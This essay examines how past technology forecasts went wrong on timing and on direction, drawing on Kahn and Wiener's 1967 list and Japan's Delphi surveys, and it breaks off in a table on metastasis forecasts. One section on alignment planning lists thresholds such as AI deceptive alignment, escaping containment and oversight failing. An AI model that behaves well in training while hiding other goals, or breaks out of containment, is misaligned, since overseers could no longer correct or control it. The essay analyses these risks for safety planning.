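# Forecasting which AI capabilities arrive first, and what past technology forecasts show about timing and direction

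## Errors of timing and errors of direction

Technology forecasting means trying to predict what people will invent, when, how well it will work and how fast it will spread. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its military. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says the field arguably began with a 1945 report to the Army Air Forces by a committee under Theodore von Karman. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. Private companies took up forecasting on a larger scale in the 1960s and 1970s, so there are now decades of predictions to compare with what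 happened.

Those old predictions matter to people planning for advanced AI, who need some idea of which abilities will come first. These planners can still prepare for the order of future capabilities if forecasters mostly misjudge dates, but not if forecasters misjudge which capabilities will arrive.

A timing error occurs when the predicted thing arrives earlier or later than forecast. A direction error is a mistake about what arrives, or in what order. The clearest case is a predicted thing that never arrives, often because something else takes its place. In 2001 a panel of medical experts gave magnetic resonance angiography, a way of imaging blood vessels without a catheter, a 100% chance of replacing coronary catheterization within 20 years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked a second panel to grade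 this forecast, and it was marked wrong. Noninvasive imaging had begun to replace the catheter at some specialist centers, but they used single-photon emission tomography instead. A forecast of "some noninvasive scan" would have passed, so the grade depends partly on how specific the forecast was.

Forecasts also get direction wrong when something important arrives that nobody predicted, or when two things arrive in the reverse of the predicted order. The second case, an order error, is hard to classify because each event, taken alone, has only come early or late.

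### Shared error and item-specific error

Once a forecast event has happened, one subtraction gives the size and sign of the miss:

*e* = actual year − forecast year

A negative *e* means the event came early. Some scorers check only whether the event fell inside a window, such as plus or minus 30% of the forecast's time span, but the signed error also shows how early or late it was. Across a set of forecasts, each item's *e* has two parts. The first is the mean *e* of the set, or shared pace error, which measures how far the forecasters misjudged the speed of the whole field. The second is the remainder after subtracting that mean, which is specific to the item.

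A hypothetical example shows why it is useful to separate errors of timing from errors of direction. A forecaster expects capability A in 2025, B in 2030 and C in 2040, and one of two outcomes follows.

| Capability | Forecast | First world | *e* | Second world | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 2022 | −3 | 2035 | +10 |
| B | 2030 | 2027 | −3 | 2027 | −3 |
| C | 2040 | 2037 | −3 | 2024 | −16 |
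| Mean | | | −3 | | −3 |

The mean error is −3 years in both worlds. In the first, every remainder is zero, so moving the whole list forward by three years would have made every date right. In the second, the remainders are +13, 0 and −13, so the same correction would fix B but leave A and C each 13 years off. The predicted order is correct in the first world and reversed in the second, but the mean error doesn't reflect this. The mean absolute error does differ, at 3 years in the first world and nearly 10 in the second, but it would also be large if everything came ten years early in the predicted order.

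Two items swap places when the earlier one slips, relative to the later one, by more than the gap between their forecast dates. A and C were forecast 15 years apart and their errors differ by 26 years, so they swap. The shared part of the errors cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so it cannot change the order, however large it is. The order is more fragile when forecast dates are close together. If a forecaster expects five capabilities within three years of one another, item errors of a year or two can reorder them, but the same errors would hardly affect the order of a list spread over half a century.

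Kendall's rank correlation, which Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, measures how closely the actual order of arrival matched the forecast. It is the number of pairs of items that arrived in the forecast order, minus the number that arrived in reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. Three items make three pairs, which all keep their order in the first world, giving +1, and all reverse in the second, giving −1. If the two orders were unrelated, the expected value would be zero. A high score on a short list is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Three items have only six possible orders, so a random guess would score +1 one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five items.

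*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. This is mildly reassuring about the average date but less so about the order, because two events are most likely to arrive in the wrong order when their forecasts miss in opposite directions.

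The wording of a question may be one source of error shared by forecasts for different capabilities. AI Impacts (2017), a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, reports modest evidence that people forecast later dates when a question names a year and asks for a probability than when it names a probability and asks for a year. Both AI experts and online workers showed this effect in a 2016 survey and its preparation. If a survey uses the same form of question for every capability, the wording affects all the forecast dates and may not change their order, though the effect could be larger for some capabilities than for others. AI Impacts does not know which wording gives more reliable answers.

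A pace error shared by all AI capabilities doesn't change their order, but it can change whether they arrive before or after laws, security measures and safety research, which have their own schedules. Suppose that in the first invented world, a government plans a safeguard for 2024 because A is forecast for 2025. The government delivers it on time, but A arrives in 2022, two years before the safeguard. So a planner cannot ignore dates even if capabilities arrive in exactly the forecast order.

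### What a published list leaves out

The usual way to score old forecasts is to check each item on a published list. This method misses whatever the list left out, so a forecaster could be right about every item and still have overlooked the most important invention of the period. Forecasters also choose how difficult their predictions are. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, pointed out in a review of long-range forecasting that one way to be right often is to make only easy forecasts, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

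Finding what a list of forecasts missed requires searching outside the list. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did this for the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the editors of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Seven of the 40 were too vague to match with any market data. Of the other 33, four had annual sales above $10 billion, mostly based on 2015 figures. Funk then searched the business press for technologies that had passed $10 billion by 2015, had not taken off by 2003 and had never appeared among the magazine's picks. Funk found eight, including smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion), the "Internet of Things" ($130 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion). The editors' closest pick to smartphones was an entry on cell-phone viruses.

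Sales are a crude test of whether a technology "arrived", and Funk picked the eight omissions with hindsight and did not mean them to be a complete list. Shekelle and Goldman used a more formal procedure. Members of their new cardiovascular panel proposed 11 innovations that the 2001 panel might have missed, discussed them, and then voted anonymously, with a two-thirds majority required. Two passed: replacing heart valves through a catheter, and cardiac resynchronization therapy, a treatment for heart failure. The Alzheimer's panel agreed without a vote on a third, brain scans that show the plaques and tangles typical of the disease. The panels had judged 15 of the 17 original forecasts to be at least directionally correct, which in this study means roughly "not altogether wrong", but that figure does not account for the three omissions. The number of omissions also depends on the voting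 rule. Drug-eluting stents were among the candidates that came closest to a two-thirds majority without reaching it, and a lower threshold could have included them.

Forecasters can also foresee a technology but misjudge what it will become. According to the National Research Council, early forecasts for the personal computer, the cell phone and the Internet went wrong because forecasters did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, in which each new user makes a technology more useful to all the others. Checking only whether the cell phone arrived on time would not have revealed this mistake.

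### Late or never

When a forecast date passes without the event, the date was wrong. It is harder to tell whether the direction was wrong too, because the event may be late or may never come. After about a century, it is still unclear which is true of nuclear fusion power. Funk dates the idea to the 1920s and the most widely used reactor design to the 1950s, and many scientists and engineers are still optimistic about it.

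Medical statisticians face the same "not yet" problem with patients who have not relapsed. Some are cured. Others will relapse after the study ends. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain the standard model for such data:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the share of all patients still free of relapse at time *t*, 1 − *p* is the share who are cured, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of the uncured who have not yet relapsed. For forecasts, 1 − *p* is the share of predicted events that will never happen, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of the remaining events that have not happened by time *t*. An observer sees only the total, and can separate its two parts only if the study runs beyond the latest time at which an uncured patient would relapse. If it stops sooner, patients who would relapse later look the same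 in the data as patients who are cured. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) makes the same point about studies that end early, and treats how long a study would have to run as a separate problem.

The tutorial illustrates this with a leukemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. Over the full period, the curve of patients without a relapse, death or failed treatment flattens out, with no events for more than a year before the end. When the same data are cut off after one year, the curve is still falling and shows no plateau. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date, in which the early estimates of survival could be far off in either direction. Because the direction was unpredictable, anyone scoring forecasts can't correct for looking too soon with a simple discount.

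The analogy has limits. Patients with one disease resemble each other much more than a fusion reactor resembles an Alzheimer's vaccine. Even for patients, the model estimates only the proportion cured, not which individuals are cured. Technologies can also start to advance again after a long period of little visible progress. *Technology Review* listed natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language, as a breakthrough in 2001. Funk's figures put its market at only $1 billion to $5 billion, far behind the smartphone. Chatbots brought the field to a mass public in late 2022, so a scorer who had counted it as a failure in 2015 would have been wrong, because it was only late.

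Short of waiting longer, a stated reason for the failure helps show whether a technology is late or will never come. For example, a rival may have taken over the job, or researchers may have hit a dead end and given up. Shekelle and Goldman built this into their grades by having their panels mark a forecast "not correct" if the innovation had proved a blind alley and no longer attracted much research. For Alzheimer's disease, the 2001 panel had given each of five innovations a 30% or 40% chance of widespread use by 2021. By 2017 none looked likely to make it, yet the new panel graded four of the five "close to correct" because the original odds were below even and research was continuing. These grades are fair as judgments on the probabilities, but they don't show whether the treatments are late or will never come.

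Vague wording makes the problem worse, because even when a predicted technology arrives, the date of its arrival is unclear. Forecasters in 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy notes that the growth of the Internet could make this true in quite different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

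The "not yet" problem affects order less than dates, because the order of a pair is known as soon as one member arrives, even if the other never does. In the second invented world, C arrives in 2024, a year before the first forecast date, so nobody can yet call A or B late. But C has arrived before both of them, so an observer would already know that the forecast had two of the three pairs in the wrong order.

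### Why alignment plans assume an order

Autonomy, persuasion and research skill matter especially for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long task without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists agency and autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running, among the dangerous capabilities. Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do, including the people who oversee the system. Research skill is the ability to do the work of scientists and engineers, especially in AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats automated AI research as a danger alongside cyberattacks and biological risks, and proposes a threshold based on how much AI progress speeds up. But research skill could also be used to make AI safe, so its early arrival might be good or bad depending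 on which other capabilities have arrived.

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, has posted what the post itself calls a "kind of rambly list" of thresholds that matter for alignment. There are nine:

1. The system can be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training while holding other goals.
2. It can reflect on its goals enough to realize that it dislikes what its training rewards.
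3. It has incentives to break out of containment that it can understand.
4. It can break out.
5. It robustly understands what humans intend.
6. It has situational awareness, a grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
7. It pursues its goals coherently across diverse circumstances.
8. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) or some other method of oversight stops working on it.
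9. It is capable enough to help humanity out of the period of acute risk.

Not all of these thresholds are strictly abilities, since the eighth depends on the overseers' tools as much as on the model. Langosco adds that the eighth need not involve deception, because a system's thoughts might become too complicated to follow. Langosco also observes that many alignment proposals rely on reaching the thresholds in a specific order, and that most of these proposals get easier the earlier a system can help end the acute risk.

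One of Langosco's own suggestions depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. Developers would make a system as capable as they can while still being sure they can contain it, assume that it is misaligned, and have it do useful work such as interpretability research. Langosco guesses that this could raise research productivity in a given field by a factor of two to ten. The scheme requires the system's research skill to become useful before the system can break out. If A in the invented example is useful help with alignment research and C is the ability to escape, the forecast has A arriving 15 years before C. In the first world, the gap is still 15 years but begins three years sooner. In the second, the system can escape 11 years before it can help.

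The length of time between two capabilities' arrivals matters as well as their order. Langosco thinks any method short of full alignment works only within a certain range of capability. Below that range, the method is brittle, and small improvements to the system can undo it. Above it, the system may reflect on its objectives and see where they conflict with human ones. A plan could therefore have the order right and still fail because the useful period lasted a month instead of the expected years.

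People can also try to change the order in which capabilities arrive. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that even small speed-ups could bring a risk-reducing capability ahead of the danger it addresses. Its main example is automating safety research early enough, relative to AI capabilities research, for safety techniques to keep up. Developers could prepare data and tests for the tasks they want automated first, or give those tasks more computing power. Forethought thinks the available head start might be only weeks or months for applications that the market already wants, and many months or even years for neglected ones. That is enough to swap two capabilities that would have arrived close together, but far too little to swap two that would have arrived 15 years apart. The order of close pairs therefore depends partly on what people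 choose to build, which is a reason to give a probability for each pair of capabilities instead of one fixed sequence.

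## Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" to arrive by 2000. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND and in 1961 co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organization that turned to long-range forecasting a few years later. The book established him as a leading futurist. Its list ranges from lasers to programmed dreams, and several people have since counted how many of the predictions came true.

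Kahn and Wiener (1967) gave a version of the same list in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, and said that these innovations would "almost certainly occur". Most readers would consider the first 25, such as better weather forecasts, to be progress. The next 25, such as new techniques for surveillance or for choosing a child's sex, were controversial. Kahn and Wiener included the last 50 because they were interesting and to show that a list this long was fairly easy to produce.

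The items share a single deadline, the year 2000, and have no individual dates. A scorer can therefore check whether each innovation arrived in time, but can't calculate a signed error for the hits or test the order of arrival. A video recorder that went on sale in 1970 would get the same score as one released in 1999.

### Albright's eight judges

Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts from industry and universities grade every item independently. The scale had five points:

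1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged each item's eight grades and counted the item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed, according to Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

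The passing mark has some odd effects. If seven judges grade an item "Okay" and the eighth grades it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the item fails. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is 2 and the item passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked grades is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

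The four best-rated forecasts were:

- inexpensive, high-capacity communication, from local to worldwide
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct broadcasts from satellites to homes
- multiple uses for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers)

The four worst-rated innovations were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and inexpensive ground-based defense against ballistic missiles.

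Accuracy also varied by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the items into nine fields and found that forecasts in computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Another abstract of the paper lists the other eight fields as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defense, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

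Roughly estimated, a little under 40% of the forecasts in those eight fields together came true, about half the rate for computing and communication. Between 15 and 20 of the hundred items plainly concern computing or communication, which at 80% gives 12 to 16 hits. That leaves about 29 to 33 hits among the other 80 to 85 items.

### Late or wrong

A "Not Yet" grade corresponds roughly to a late arrival, and an "Oops" to an error of direction, but an average can't separate the two. An average of 3 could come from eight grades of "Not Yet", or from four of "Okay" and four of "Oops". The overall scores therefore show that more than half of the innovations had not arrived by 2000 in a form that satisfied the panel, but not how many of those were only late.

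Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, went through the list separately and was surprised to get a similar result. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century, another 25% were close, and about a quarter were neither. The 25% were not necessarily late, because "close" could also describe an innovation that arrived on time but didn't quite match the wording.

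Some of the innovations Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 arrived later. One was "relatively effective appetite and weight control". Millions of people began taking drugs that fit this description in the 2020s, though it had looked like one of the sillier items in the late 1990s. Kahn and Wiener also expected recoverable boosters for economical space launches. The Space Shuttle's boosters were recoverable, but the Shuttle was never cheap, and SpaceX did not refly the first stage of an orbital rocket until 2017. If the drugs and the reflown rocket count as the predicted events, each came roughly 20 years after the deadline.

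Nuclear excavation looks more like an error of direction. The United States and the Soviet Union both experimented with it and gave up, and Shekelle and Goldman's panels marked this kind of dead end "not correct". Nobody has lit a city with an artificial moon either, and there is little reason to try because electric lighting works well enough.

The list contains both kinds of error, but Albright's averages don't show the proportions. Going by Hines's grades, late items could make up as many as half of the misses, if nearly everything graded "close" eventually arrived. A proper count would need a date for each item that has arrived and a judgment about which of the others people have stopped working on.

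### How much depends on the scorer

Other scorers have been much harsher. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish technology journalist, counted only about 20 of the hundred innovations as having happened by 2000, with unclear cases counted as failures. Albright's panel rated lasers, the first item on the list, among the four best forecasts, but Rantanen put them with the rest because people used lasers less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted.

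Leonard Richardson scored 135 predictions from the book and found 27 hits and 22 partial hits. The book lists the main hundred innovations, 25 "less likely" ones and ten "radical possibilities", which also add up to 135. If those are the items Richardson scored, the total includes 35 that Kahn and Wiener considered less likely or did not expect at all, so a lower success rate is natural.

| Scorer | Items | Hits | Partial or close |
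|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | about 45 | not counted separately |
| Hines | 100 | 49 | 25 |
| Rantanen | 100 | about 20 | counted with the misses |
| Richardson | 135 | 27 | 22 |

The different lengths of the lists can't explain the whole difference in hit rates. Even if all 27 of Richardson's full hits came from the main hundred, the rate would be 27%, compared with Albright's 45%. If all the partial hits came from it too, the total would be 49%. Most of the disagreement could therefore be about how much credit to give a prediction that only partly came true.

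Albright's judges also disagreed widely about how many of the forecasts had come true. Muehlhauser observes that they agreed most about items with a plain meaning, such as direct satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Many items also combine several predictions. Number 76 predicts that computers will be used for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, traffic control and several other jobs, and "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". A judge in 2002 had to give the whole item one grade, even though computers did some of these jobs in 2000 and the last part describes the chatbots of the 2020s much better than anything available at the time.

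### Were the forecasters overconfident?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for every innovation on the list, one could find a responsible opinion that there was "a great likelihood" of its arrival before 2000, usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates", but they did not give a probability for each item.

Muehlhauser considers two readings of Kahn and Wiener's forecast. On the first, they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. On the second, they only agreed that 90 to 95 of them had "a great likelihood" of happening, which might mean a probability of 65% to 90%. The second reading reduces their overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. If ninety of the innovations had a 65% chance each, about 58 would be expected to happen, even if the other ten all failed.

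Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If Kahn and Wiener thought the main hundred were more likely than that, they must have given each a probability above 83%. About 45% came true, so this would be extreme overconfidence. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites research in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

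The argument is good, but it assumes that Kahn and Wiener considered every item on the first list more likely than every item on the second. They may have meant only that a typical item on the first list was more likely than a typical item on the second. The phrase "almost certainly" in *Daedalus* supports Muehlhauser's reading. But Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes this to apply to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book, and treats the technology list as a set of real predictions.

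The hundred items were also not independent predictions. Human hibernation appears twice, and a general slowdown in technology, which probably did occur, would have delayed many items together. The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that productivity in the United States and most other developed countries grew more slowly in the quarter-century after 1970 than in the quarter-century before. Forecasters who expected the postwar pace to continue would have been too early in most fields at once, and more overconfident about the pace of change than about individual inventions. But electronics did not slow down with the rest, so moving every date back by the same number of years would not have corrected the list.

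Muehlhauser's other main caveat is the lack of a baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to put probabilities on the same hundred items, so it is hard to know which hits were impressive. The high score in computing is particularly hard to interpret. Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, read predictions about computers published between the mid-1940s and 1964. They concluded that only experts writing before 1950 failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. So "pervasive business use of computers" may have been a fairly ordinary prediction by 1967.

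### Did visible trends make computing predictable?

Albright's more interesting explanation for the gap between fields is that the technologies behind computers and communication had been getting visibly and steadily better and cheaper by 1967. In 1965, Gordon Moore had pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, a pattern later called Moore's law. On Albright's account, better components made more complex applications possible. Lower costs also made it cheaper to experiment, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept the trend going. The advice for forecasters is to look for other technologies with similar trends.

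A fast trend would help with a list like Kahn and Wiener's because a forecaster could misjudge its pace and still be right that an application would arrive by the deadline. Suppose an application becomes practical once the cost of some component has fallen by a factor of a thousand. This takes 20 years if the cost halves every two years, and 30 if it halves every three. A forecaster who expected the faster pace and got the slower one would be wrong by a decade, but the application would still arrive within the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener allowed. If the cost falls by only 10% a year, the wait is about 66 years and the forecast fails. A list could therefore have an 80% hit rate despite large errors in the dates.

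However, Albright arrived at this explanation after seeing which field had done well, and only one had. Computing differed from the other fields in many ways. For instance, its products needed less regulatory approval than drugs, and some of its items may have been easier. The list is therefore not an independent test of the trend explanation.

Fye and colleagues, using a different collection of forecasts, also found that those about computers were more accurate than most, as were those about autonomous and robotic technologies. This makes it less likely that the gap was an accident of Albright's panel or of Kahn and Wiener's choices. But Fye and colleagues didn't identify the cause, and they describe the difference as "an observation not explained by the data set".

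Steady trends are also common outside computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015) write in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the costs of many technologies tend to fall exponentially, at rates that depend on the technology. If so, having a steady trend can't be what set computing apart, though the speed of its trend might be, as in the example above.

Kay's article raises a harder problem, which is that some trends stop. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and thirty years later they could cross it in six hours by jumbo jet. Somebody who extended that trend in 1967 would have expected giant supersonic jets, as Kahn and Wiener did, but at the end of the century the flight was essentially the same. Kay thinks anyone who projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials, drugs and lifestyle would have expected far too much. Albright could reply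 that the trend to watch was cost, and that supersonic flight was never getting cheap. That defense is reasonable, but it narrows the rule "follow the visible trend". A forecaster in 1967 would also have needed a reason to think chips would keep improving for another 33 years and aircraft would not.

Even in computing, the trend was a better guide to how much would change than to what people would buy. Kay credits Kahn and Wiener with foreseeing fax machines, electronic banking and perhaps the mobile phone, but says they missed miniaturization and expected people to use terminals connected to a large central computer. Item 75 fits this criticism, since it predicts shared computers that homes and businesses would use "on a metered basis". Rantanen likewise names the personal computer as the most notable omission. This is slightly unfair because item 84 is a home computer that would "run" the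 household and communicate with the outside world. But for decades, most people who wanted computing power at home bought their own machines rather than paying for metered use. Metered computing returned on a large scale with the cloud in the 2000s, after the forecast's deadline.

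## Japan's expert surveys since 1971

In 1971 the Japanese government published the first of a series of surveys that give each technology its own forecast year, whereas Kahn and Wiener had given a hundred innovations one shared deadline. It has repeated the surveys about every five years, and expert panels have since graded the early ones. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes Japan as the only country with an unbroken series of such surveys.

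The surveys look about thirty years ahead. The 1971 survey had 644 topics. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research body, took over the surveys in 1992, when there were 1,149 topics, and still runs them. NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) announced about 836 topics and a horizon of 2055.

Committees of specialists write the topics for each survey. Each topic is a sentence about a future event, worded to show what stage the technology should have reached: understood by scientists, developed by engineers, put to practical use, or widely used. In a two-round Delphi survey, a large group of experts then estimates when each event will happen. NISTEP uses the median answer as the forecast year. NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010) drew 3,337 replies in its first round and 2,900 in its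 second. Respondents skipped topics they knew nothing about.

Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, examined how repeating the survey questions changes the forecasts. The range of dates narrowed for about half of the topics, and the forecast date moved two or three years further into the future for about a fifth. The narrower range is weak evidence that a date is right, because respondents have learned what their colleagues think but nothing new about the technology.

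### How much of the 70% is partial

For the 2010 report, twelve panels graded the topics of the first five surveys by consensus as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. Yokoo reports that about 70% had been at least partially realized. The five surveys contain 4,320 topics, an average of 360 per panel, and the panels were scheduled to grade them in a single meeting that also dealt with the new survey.

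NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) graded a forecast "partially realized" when one of several predicted things had happened, when part of a requirement had been met, or when vague wording left the outcome open to interpretation. The table shows how much this grade affects the results. Most of the figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, which compares the surveys when each was about 20 years old.

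| Survey | Topics in survey | Year of grading | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1996 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1977 row uses NISTEP's counts. The Institute for Future Engineering lists 63% as partially realized and 16% as not realized for that survey, but 63% appears to be NISTEP's total for full and partial realization combined.

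The success rate stays between 63% and 71% when partial grades are included, but falls from 28% to 10% when they are not. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that later surveys had more topics about widespread use, which are hard to grade and often graded "partial". But the share of these topics rose only from 19% to 27%, too little to explain the whole fall. Another likely cause is that the committees stopped including easy topics. Topics with relatively near forecast dates made up 24% of the 1971 survey and less than 2% of the 1992 survey.

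### The 30% that did not shrink

According to Yokoo, the share of fully realized topics grows with time, but the unrealized 30% does not shrink. Yokoo concludes that these topics were either impossible within a few decades or had become obsolete or meaningless. If so, most of these misses were errors of direction, since forecasts that were only late should eventually come true.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Yokoo's chart compares surveys that differ in both age and topics. In the table, the 1971 survey already had far more full successes at age 20 than the 1992 survey did, so its lead in 2009 can't come only from the extra waiting time. Grading the same survey twice is a better test. Panels found 36% of the 1971 topics unrealized in 1989, and NISTEP found 36% again in 1996. However, seven years is a short wait, and the share of full successes fell from 28% to 26%.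 Realized technologies rarely become unrealized, so the graders or the selection of topics must have changed a little.

Some of the unrealized topics were only late. In 1996 the panels counted widespread use of electric cars within cities as a failure, along with a system for individuals to search public statistics easily at any time. Both are now ordinary in many countries. The share of forecasts that will never come true could therefore be well below 30%. It could also be higher, because the main part of a forecast graded as partly realized may have failed.

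### Which fields did well

Yokoo found that information technology had a high rate of full realization. Health, life science, safety and the environment had high rates when partial realization was included, while transport and energy had low rates. NISTEP's grades from 1996 show how large these differences were. Each cell gives the fully realized share, followed by the share realized at least in part.

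| Field | 1971 survey | 1977 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 34% / 65% | 42% / 64% |
| Health and medical care | 19% / 82% | 17% / 83% |
| Environment (pollution in 1971) | 10% / 60% | 6% / 55% |
| Transport | 10% / 25% | 5% / 40% |
| Energy | 13% / 25% | 14% / 24% |
| All graded topics | 26% / 64% | 21% / 63% |

Albright's judges put computing and communication far ahead of every other American field, but in Japan information technology was only average by the looser standard. The Japanese information technology predictions that did come true usually came true as written. In medicine, by contrast, researchers made some progress on more than four-fifths of the predictions but fully achieved fewer than one in five. Environmental predictions did less well in 1996 than in Yokoo's later summary, perhaps because the later surveys had different topics or because more of the old predictions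 had come true by then.

Space forecasts did best in the 1977 survey, with 44% fully realized and 94% at least partly realized. NISTEP notes that space programs are usually national policy. Forecasting a program the government has already planned is partly predicting whether the government will keep to its plan, so this score is weak evidence of how well experts foresee inventions.

### Why predictions failed

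The panels also gave a reason for each failure, choosing among five.

| Reason | Example of an unrealized topic | Survey | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | A vaccine against HIV | 1992 | 2003 |
| Cost | Economical mining of deep-sea minerals | 1992 | 2006 |
| Social obstacles | Organ transplants nearly as common as in Europe and the United States | 1992 | 2001 |
| Low need | Programming computers by voice | 1977 | 1996 |
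| Alternative technology | Widespread use of optical memory cards, for example for digital books | 1987 | 1997 |

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and in medicine it accounted for more than 75% of failures. Cost mattered much more in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, where it was sometimes the main obstacle. Social obstacles and low need were more common in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had many topics about society.

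The energy topics of 1977 show how one wrong assumption can spoil many forecasts. The experts answered soon after the oil crisis, when replacing petroleum seemed urgent, and the topics included several alternative fuels, such as liquefied coal. Oil prices later stabilized, and the alternatives were too expensive. NISTEP's panels blamed social problems for many of the failures in nuclear power. These errors are hard to classify as errors of timing or direction, because a long period of expensive oil could have revived some of the projects.

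The need for a technology can also grow later. Programming by voice looked pointless when the panels graded it, but people can now describe a program aloud to an AI system and get working code. The forecasts were most clearly wrong about direction where an alternative technology did the job instead.

### Why other technologies replaced so many in communications

Communications was the field where alternative technologies most often displaced the forecast ones. Yokoo's Japanese original, *Were the Technologies Named in Past Forecast Surveys Realized?* (2010), attributes about 30% of the failed communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to an alternative technology.

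The best example is ISDN, the Integrated Services Digital Network, which carries digital voice and data over telephone networks. Respondents to the 1992 survey predicted that by 2004 an international ISDN would cover almost every country and connect automatically to Japan's, and they rated this among the 100 most important topics. Countries did get connected, but mostly through the Internet, which does not require ISDN because it can run over many kinds of line.

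Ten years earlier, the 1982 survey had predicted that by 1994 an international data network would cover almost every country and connect directly to Japan's domestic network. Yokoo lists this among the successes. The two predictions describe nearly the same service, but the later one also named the technology that would provide it. Other surveys predicted worldwide hotel and travel reservations, access to foreign databanks, and electronic libraries with films and pictures. None of these predictions mentioned the Internet, but Yokoo counts them as at least partly realized because the services arrived.

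This suggests why displacement is so common in the field. Engineers can usually send the same message by several methods, so a useful service rarely depends on one of them, whereas a drug that stops a disease has fewer substitutes. Once many people have adopted a method, network effects also make its rivals less attractive. The committees add to the displacement by sometimes including incompatible technologies as alternative futures, since these can't all succeed.

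The panels probably undercounted how often other technologies displaced the predicted ones. The 1987 survey predicted electronic newspapers delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcast and scrambled for anyone who had not paid. The panels attributed the failure of this forecast to low need, but people did want to read newspapers on screens, and they got them through the Internet.

Displacement also happens outside communications. The 1987 and 1992 surveys predicted large amorphous silicon solar cells that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. This had not happened by 2009, and NISTEP's committee kept the goal of cheap, large and efficient thin-film cells but no longer named the material.

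### A forecast that kept moving and one that came early

Preventing metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, has been a topic in most of the surveys, and the forecast year moved later every time.

| Survey | Forecast year for preventing metastasis | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
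| 2010 | 2023 (technique), 2032 (general clinical use) | 13, 22 |

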